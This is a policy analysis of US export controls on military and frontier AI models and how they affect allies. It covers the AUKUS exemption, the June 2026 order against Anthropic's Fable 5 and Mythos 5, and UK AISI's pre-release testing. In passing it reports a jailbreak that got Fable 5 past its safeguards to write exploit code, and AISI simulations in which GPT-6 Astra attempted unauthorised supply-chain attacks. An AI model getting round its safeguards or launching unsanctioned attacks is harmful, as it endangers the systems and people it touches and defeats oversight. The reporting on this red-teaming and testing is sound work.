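| Classified model that makes an underwater drone harder to detect | Yes | Classified techniques for reducing such a vehicle's signature |
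| Classified general-purpose model | Perhaps not | None that fits by purpose |

A general-purpose model could still be a problem if its developers trained it on classified sonar designs, because a user might be able to extract them. An exporter could argue that the weights aren't "directly related" to sonar, since they have thousands of other uses. An official could reply that the transfer still includes excluded technical data. I expect the official's view to prevail within the government, because a mistaken approval can't be undone. Restricted Data is outside ITAR and would need the nuclear route.

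A British analyst who uses a military model on American servers doesn't receive the weights, but some of the model's answers may be technical data. American engineers who help the analyst use it may also be providing a defence service. The exemption covers services as well as goods, so much the same checklist would apply. The final rule confirms that an American company can need a licence to advise Australia on certain classified systems even when all the information comes from Australia, because the US government also wants to control how allies use American expertise.

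Sealed servers, a possible compromise when an ally wants a model hosted in its own country, look a little easier to export. The list excludes some anti-tamper technology from the exemption, but not equipment with that protection already built in. The United States might therefore send a sealed server under the exemption without sharing the design of its anti-tamper protection.

### An invented sonar model for a British contractor

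Suppose an American defence company has built Curlew, an unclassified model that identifies submarines from the sounds a ship's towed sonar picks up. The company wants to send the model's weights to a contractor in Dorset that fits sonar to Royal Navy frigates. The contractor is an Authorized User, the company has registered with the State Department, and the sale is worth $4 million.

Curlew meets the conditions on territory, parties and value, and if the contractor only installs it, no military equipment is being manufactured abroad. But it falls under the excluded list, which covers every article in two Munitions List entries on underwater acoustic systems, along with directly related technical data. Those entries include sonar that can detect submarines and then track, locate or identify them. The exclusion applies regardless of classification, so removing secrets from the model wouldn't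 make it eligible.

The American company therefore needs a licence or another authorisation. Based on the State Department's average, it might wait two or three weeks, which is tolerable for a frigate programme. Updates would be more troublesome, because engineers may want to retrain Curlew after every voyage as new submarines appear and old ones are fitted with different propellers. The company would need an authorisation broad enough to cover later versions and the recordings sent back to America.

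A government programme could use a different exemption, which covers exports under formal armaments cooperation agreements. The Pentagon and the Ministry of Defence might agree to develop Curlew together under one of these and so avoid section 126.7. The partners haven't published the legal basis for sharing their P-8A algorithms, but such an agreement would explain how they could do it. This exemption helps governments more than it helps small companies without a government sponsor.

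### An invented general-purpose model for a London laboratory

Meridian is a harder case. It is a general-purpose model that a contractor has built for the US Department of War, which has classified it as Secret. The department wants a London laboratory, a British company with an American parent, to test the model and improve its reasoning.

Meridian probably comes under Category XVII, which covers classified articles that no other category describes. The laboratory must become an Authorized User itself, because its parent's registration in the United States extends only to American subsidiaries. Its cloud provider may have to become one too. The weights must stay in Britain, and an engineer on holiday in Spain can't work on them from there.

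The excluded list may not stop the transfer if Meridian's developers kept excluded material out of its training data, though they would need good records to prove it. State Department guidance calls for calculating value per shipment, which works well for torpedoes but is harder to apply to a model. A copy of Meridian costs almost nothing to make, but training it may have cost more than a billion dollars, and a rival might pay a great deal for it. If officials used the training cost, one shipment would far exceed the value threshold.

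Whether the manufacturing condition applies depends on what the laboratory does. Testing Meridian isn't manufacturing in any normal sense, but improving its reasoning might produce a new classified model in London. Because ITAR treats every classified article on the Munitions List as significant military equipment, an official could call that manufacturing such equipment abroad. The problem would be clearer if the United States sent the laboratory a secret training method so that it could build such models itself.

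Even if Meridian passes all this, the laboratory still needs a facility clearance (the British government's approval for its site to hold classified material), cleared staff, and a US foreign disclosure decision that covers the company as well as the British government. The exemption would save the laboratory one licence, which was never likely to be the main obstacle.

Success would also bring new restrictions, because Authorized Users agree that anything they produce from technical data or services exported under the exemption remains subject to American re-export rules. If the laboratory used Meridian's secret methods in its next commercial model, the United States could claim the right to control where that model was exported. A careful laboratory would keep the Meridian team and its computers separate from the rest of its work, and might reasonably decide that the contract wasn't worth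 it.

### Rules without much equipment

The most common complaint about Pillar II is that the governments have reformed the rules but delivered very little. John Healey, then the British defence secretary, more or less accepted this in Singapore, saying that for too long the partners had "talked too much and delivered too little" but that this had now changed. His Australian counterpart, Richard Marles, pointed to the "real money" behind the signature project, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026).

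The money and the September torpedo launch are better evidence of progress than the number of Authorized Users, which measures who may trade and not what they have built. The launch was still a test, though, and the torpedo was unarmed. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), published on 3 December by the Australian think tank ASPI, Bryce Barros argues that successful experiments don't by themselves put equipment in military users' hands. He wants the partners to start from a shared military problem, check whether existing equipment could solve it, and experiment only where it can't. He would then measure the time from an agreed need to the first equipment in service. In *AUKUS Turns Five*, Edel (2026) judges the past five years more favourably but also thinks the partnership has to prove that what it has built can be relied on.

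Barros's test would suit AI well, because a shared model that waits two years for approval may be several generations out of date by the time a navy installs it, and a count of trials would not show this.

The export reform arguably had to come first, since companies won't plan joint products that they can't legally exchange. More than four-fifths of the sampled requests involved nothing on the excluded list. That figure looks good, but it gives a spare part the same weight as a new submarine sensor, and Pillar II exists mainly for items like the sensor.

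Squire Patton Boggs point out that the list excludes classified payloads for uncrewed underwater vehicles from the export exemption, so the exemption may not cover the payloads the partners have just agreed to build as their signature project. One company had already warned the State Department that this entry would disrupt Pillar II. The department refused to change it in December 2025 because it wanted to keep reviewing exports of such critical technology case by case. Five months later, the defence ministers made a political promise to take "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). The law firm found no published amendment as of 1 June.

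The export exemption also covers only sales by companies, not the Pentagon's own sales to foreign governments. A State Department official told Congress in 2023 that the vast majority of US–Australian defence trade goes through government sales, and in January 2026 the department said it wasn't changing the process for those sales to Britain or Australia. The reforms would therefore make no difference if Washington sold Australia a secret model directly.

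### Computing and the Genesis Mission

An ally that can lawfully receive a large model also needs computers to run it, and AUKUS provides none. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The mission serves national security as well as science. Britain already works with several of those laboratories on warheads, but neither the Mutual Defence Agreement nor AUKUS gives British or Australian scientists access to the platform.

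If the US government builds its most capable scientific models there, allied researchers could be shut out of both the work and the results. The arrangement is also somewhat lopsided, because London-based Google DeepMind is helping the programme while the British government has no guaranteed access to it. DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would give all the Energy Department's national laboratories early access to some of its scientific AI tools.

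The American reply is that American taxpayers fund this national programme, and many Americans can't see its data either. The order also allows international scientific collaboration, so the department could admit allied researchers by separate agreement without giving them access to the classified parts. Britain and Australia would have a stronger case if they offered something specific in return, such as data from their own laboratories or time on British machines like Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol. Even then, AUKUS membership would at most help them get their request considered. The Energy Department would decide who could use the computers, and the disclosure and export rules would still apply to whatever those users took home.

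## Export licences for models that are restricted but not classified

The AUKUS exemption covers military technology, which the State Department controls. Most AI models are commercial products, and an exporter who needs a licence for one applies to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licensing under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. These rules let the United States keep a model from allies without classifying it. The Biden administration wrote a rule of this kind in January 2025, with generous exceptions for close allies, but nobody enforced it. In June 2026 a letter from the Trump administration to one company cut off every ally in an evening.

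### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of it dealt with advanced chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached by then. The rule didn't apply to models whose developers had published the weights for anyone to download, or to closed models weaker than the best of these.

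Companies headquartered in the United States or any of eighteen allies and partners could have received model weights without an individual licence if they met certain conditions. The eighteen included Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe, but not Israel or Poland, although Poland is in NATO. A London laboratory would have been eligible whether its owner was British or American.

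Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The rule was also narrower than what came later. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the rule controlled weights and not models as such. A British bank could have kept sending questions to a very large model in Virginia, because the weights would have stayed there.

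### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of cyber defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

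At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use one. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs licences for particular items. BIS had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, but apparently never about an AI model. The letter formally imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, so Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve a British hospital, for example. That made no practical difference on a Friday evening, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It switched off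 both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

Foreign staff lost access too, including those working in the United States for Anthropic or its customers. A British researcher in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for example, could no longer use a model they might have helped to build. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could apply any similar order more selectively in future.

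The immediate damage abroad was probably smaller than some coverage suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which is hardly long enough to build a hospital system around it, yet The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing a tool they had built into their work. *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) makes the more worrying point that the same order could come after a model has been running in banks and public services for a year.

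Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June, but the restrictions stayed in place. Lutnick first eased them on 26 June, in a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption included foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, but the letter didn't address Fable 5. Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while the licence requirement remained for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

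The trusted partners were all American. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls them "a set of US organizations", and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says this was no surprise. An engineer's nationality no longer mattered if their employer was approved. A British citizen working for an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but an equally trustworthy engineer at a British power company could not.

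On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, eighteen days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad because Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign partners.

Anthropic had by then promised to give US agencies early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and to set aside computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the lifting of the controls to these commitments. The department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

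### The case for the order and the case against

The government worried that someone could strip away Fable's safeguards and be left with something close to Mythos. Amazon researchers had reported a "jailbreak", a prompting method that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In the copy of the letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models.

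That weekend David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a highly credible partner of both the company and the government had found the jailbreak (Fortune, 2026). By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government had then imposed the control reluctantly and hoped Fable could return to general release as soon as possible.

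Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body. He also said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

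Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed very little. It tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could reproduce it. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence gained nothing from this jailbreak that it couldn't get from a Chinese model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the order was making it harder for defenders to find and fix flaws.

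The tests are strong evidence against the order, though Anthropic had an interest in the result and completed its review over the following two weeks. Officials deciding on 12 June had a report that the safeguards could be bypassed, and no assurance that the next bypass would be as harmless. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would give users access to a wide range of hacking abilities. A short pause to investigate was defensible on those facts, but eighteen days is harder to defend, and so is making a British bank wait longer than an American one.

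CAISI's role is also unclear. Kessler described it as the place where the department assesses models, but Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if, for example, CAISI reached its view after the letter went out. The government hasn't published an assessment that would resolve this.

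In response to the pressure, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Many of the critics objected mainly to the procedure. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement, and Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew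 BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409. Allies could read a published rule, although it would take longer to issue than a private letter.

The Pentagon had also already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. During the shutdown, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon was right to throw the company out. It is reasonable to suspect a grudge, but this isn't evidence that the Commerce Department acted on one.

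City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeats a report that the US government never meant to target Britain or Europe, and wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether. That would explain why officials restricted access by nationality, even though an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign one. Export law was the tool available to them, and it works by restricting foreigners. If the report is right, allies lost access because of how export law works, and officials need not have judged them untrustworthy.

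### Is using a model from abroad an export?

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick's letter relied on was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The Act mentions informing a person that they need a licence, as the letter did. But the section concerns technologies that an interagency process has identified, and Kessler told Congress that the letter had gone through no interagency review. The government could answer that officials from several departments had put AI on their list of candidates years before.

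The other ground was section 744.22(b), a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding some factual basis. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Officials could reply that a rule confined to China wouldn't stop a Chinese agency from opening an account through a front company in London. That is a fair argument for checking customers carefully, but a weaker one for cutting off GCHQ.

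Both grounds also depend on export law covering AI models. The regulations control "technology", meaning roughly the information required to develop, produce or use another item. The letter didn't identify that item. The definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, long before it could have referred to today's AI models.

The biggest dispute is about remote use. Someone in London who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights stay in a data centre. In advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if they receive no controlled technology or source code. The cloud industry has relied on those opinions, and they were still on the BIS website when the department sent its letter. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown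 Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented application of export law to the mere use of a model.

The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress at the end of June, would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this authority yet. The bill is some evidence of that, but not proof, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

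The department's best argument is probably that a model's output can itself be an export. Ordinary cloud software adds up a customer's figures, but a capable model can write new technical instructions, such as working code for breaking into a network. If that code counts as controlled technology, it is exported when it appears on a screen in London. Mayer Brown mentions a narrower reading of the letter along these lines, in which BIS is concerned with the models' offensive output and not with models in general. But that theory supports controlling the dangerous answers, and requiring a licence for every answer, including a recipe or a translated email, goes much further.

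The order may have been easier to defend legally where it applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. An engineer who works directly with source code and weights has access to the model itself, and the deemed export rule was written for cases like that. For customers who only type questions, the government would have had to persuade a court to set aside the government's own advice of 2009, 2011 and 2014.

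### The Legion lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. Legion had built its platform around Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

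That was almost the only kind of argument available. The Act exempts export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was hasty or badly reasoned.

No ruling on Legion's claims is publicly known. The government lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which may well have made the case moot, since American courts don't normally decide disputes that are over. Legion could argue that the department might impose the controls again, and courts sometimes accept that argument. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find negotiation faster. It probably is, but if every company settles, no court will decide whether remote use is an export,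 and allied customers' access will still be subject to a power the government may not have.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Telegraph, whose report The Next Web and City AM relay, quoted an unnamed source close to President Trump as saying there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. Administration officials indicated that if they relaxed the order, they would more likely do so for everyone than for particular allies.

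This evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. One anonymous person predicted a refusal, and neither government has published a request or a reply. But the prediction fits what happened, since Britain regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, on the same day and terms as everyone else.

British ministers concluded that the country needed more AI of its own. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the most advanced AI in the world had been "cut off for everyone in Britain", and linked this to defence, since drones and cybersecurity now depend on the best models. The ban also had a drawback for the United States. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy pointed out in The Stack that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't help Anthropic while the ban lasted.

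Key concluded in the New Statesman that week that the order made "no exception for best friends". She also described a new forecast by a group of European researchers and investors. In it, countries get tiered access to American AI and Britain is in the top tier because it belongs to the Five Eyes, whereas in June all foreigners were in the same tier.

The European Union fared slightly worse than Britain in one respect, because it lost an offer of access to Mythos within days. Anthropic had made the offer in early June after weeks of negotiation. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said he looked forward to "intensifying" the talks, and that the EU could use an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime. Turning to a rival company helps only if Washington doesn't restrict both companies at once. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted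 partners at the US government's request.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, delegates raised with Lutnick the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners so that they could access frontier models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

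If the trusted partner were Britain itself, its government could presumably decide which hospitals and agencies used a model. If the partners were instead individual companies, Washington could approve one British bank and refuse another, and the British government might have no say in either decision.

The allies argued that better tools would help them defend themselves against China and other rivals. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described this as an appeal in Washington's own terms, but reported that the talks were exploratory and that nobody had agreed to anything.

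On the last day, President Macron took up the idea with the other leaders and the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). At a closed lunch with Trump and other leaders, Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports no binding outcomes. The leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to a Reuters report carried by the Danish newspaper B.T. in *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026).

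There is no public sign that the G7 had set up such a scheme by December. The controls were lifted two weeks after the summit, which removed the urgency. The phrase "trusted partners" is still used elsewhere, but its meaning varies. In Lutnick's letter of 26 June, it meant American organisations. Under Executive Order 14409, it means whoever gets early access to a new model after the government does, which may or may not include allies.

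Since June, allies appear to have had access more as customers than as treaty partners. Before the order, Anthropic had planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries through Project Glasswing, and it resumed that work with the government once the controls ended. The company proposes partners and the US government can object. Trusted partners have so far had no part in designing such controls, though Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that they should, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

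### Why no alliance agreement helped

No alliance agreement is known to have given anyone an exemption. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order explicitly included nationals of allied countries. The only publicly reported exemptions before 30 June were those in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, and they depended on a person's employer. The main agreements between the United States and Britain simply deal with other things:

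| Agreement | Why it gave Britain no right to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Mutual Defence Agreement | It covers atomic cooperation for defence, and these were general-purpose commercial models |
| UKUSA and Five Eyes sharing | It covers what intelligence agencies collect and produce, not a company's products |
| AUKUS exemption | It removes the need for State Department licences, and this was a Commerce Department requirement |
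| General security agreement | It protects classified information once shared, and the models weren't classified |
| US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal (2025) | It is a non-binding statement of intentions, which Key described in June as "still on ice" |

Britain might have had more options if the models had been classified. A British agency that wants a classified model can find an American counterpart to sponsor its request, which American officials judge against written criteria. Under export control law, the exporter applies for the licence. Anthropic could therefore ask for permission to serve Britain, but the British government could not apply itself and telephoned the White House instead.

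The Commerce Department's ordinary rules favour allies. Many dual-use items can go to Britain or Australia without a licence but need one to go to China. These advantages depend on lists of countries in published regulations, and a letter requiring a licence for all foreign nationals bypasses those lists. If the department wrote a regular control on AI models, it could restore the advantages by listing allies, as the Diffusion Rule did with eighteen countries.

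Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act more quickly by using 0Y521, a temporary category for newly sensitive items, while it works out a permanent control. BIS did this in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Under the same rule, exports of AI models to Britain and Australia would need a licence.

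## Giving an ally's government testers access before release

No alliance agreement gave Britain a right to Fable 5, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test the model's safeguards before it went on sale. American companies have given AISI early access to leading models since soon after the British government founded it in November 2023. This access is voluntary, so the companies can end it, and the White House can ask them to. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request a few weeks later.

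### What the testers do

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Both test models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to get past the safeguards meant to block such uses.

Testers often need a model's safeguards switched off to measure its abilities properly, because a determined criminal may find a way round them. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model before its public release, without its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. The testers simulated everything the model could reach, so it couldn't harm anyone. Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI could make that comparison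 only because it had access to successive generations of models.

Testers can do this work through the company's servers, but they may be using a more dangerous version of the model than any customer gets, so the security of their accounts is very important.

CAISI has agreements with the main American developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, while the partnerships that Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024 continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements are also voluntary, but CAISI's parent department can restrict a company's exports, while AISI has no comparable power over an American company. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) calls AISI's early access a system of patronage that depends on American companies and, officials now suspect, on the US government.

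### The 2024 memorandum

In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding that joined the work of CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart. The two governments agreed to develop common ways of testing models, share information about risks, explore exchanges of staff, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The institutes soon went further, jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them in late 2024, and published the results.

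The memorandum is a weak basis for demanding access, though. It records what two governments intend to do, and the models belong to companies that didn't sign it. Any sharing must also comply with each country's laws and contracts. If Anthropic gives CAISI a model under a confidentiality agreement, CAISI can't simply give its login to AISI. And if the US government classified CAISI's findings, AISI would still need a foreign disclosure decision to see them.

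### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the classified cyber benchmark. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not name CAISI, although the Commerce Department has a consulting role through the institute that houses CAISI.

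The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, and each part of it leaves a question for allies:

| What a developer can do under the framework | What the order leaves open for an ally |
|---|---|
| Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model | Whether an allied government can learn the answer |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners" | Whether an ally's testers count as partners, and whether they must wait if they do |
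| Work with the government to choose the partners that get early access | Whether Washington can turn down testers the company wants |

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order doesn't forbid a developer from showing the model to others in the meantime. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that "other trusted partners" has no definition. Early access under the order is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. An official could read that purpose as covering AISI, but the order doesn't mention allied governments, and the infrastructure operators it mentions elsewhere are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

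Another clause provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority for requiring a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described the pre-release reviews as "nominally voluntary". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called that arrangement voluntary too, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

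### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House had finalised the framework by 4 August but had not published it. This was only weeks after AI agents had broken into companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Members of Congress were already attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). By 3 September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to Hale (2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

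GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* cites people familiar with a private meeting, who said officials had told AI companies that the government would review only "closed" models, which their developers don't publish. That limits the effect on Britain a little, because AISI can download an open model and test it without asking anyone. But it needs the developer's help to test a closed model properly.

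CAISI has also reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its reviews of models. British testers, like anyone else, could previously compare their own results with the American ones. They may still get CAISI's findings privately under the 2024 memorandum, but the British public and smaller allies without such an arrangement can't. AISI still publishes, so the US government can read much of Britain's testing while sharing less in return.

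### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company hadn't given the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

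Anthropic's launch announcement described the model as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not say whether the institute had access to the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it didn't.

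Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. OpenAI classed Astra's hacking ability as "critical", so a fear of dangerous models in general can't explain the difference.

At least part of the explanation came on 24 September, when Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said that the United States went first "because they're American companies"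 and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

It's unclear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, takes it to include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The other accounts refer only to new models, without naming them. It's also unclear whether Google DeepMind, which has a research partnership with AISI, received a similar request.

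The official's claim of a consistent policy fits the Astra test if OpenAI let US agencies go first and still left AISI some time before the release. In that case, the policy shortened AISI's testing. With Mythos 5.1, it meant that AISI did no pre-release test at all. The White House may have asked for that, or Anthropic may have been cautious after losing its two best models for eighteen days in June. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier AI.

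### The reversal and the November models

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give their models to AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in the Straits Times, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond. Neither government is known to have confirmed the change. The report doesn't say whether AISI can start testing at the same time as the Americans or must still wait.

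The events of November are consistent with a reversal but don't prove one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. On 1 December, UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of the model on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI ran the tests with the safeguards disabled, so OpenAI must have given it special access at some point, possibly after the release.

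Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on a study by the American evaluator METR in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. It is unclear whether AISI also got the model early.

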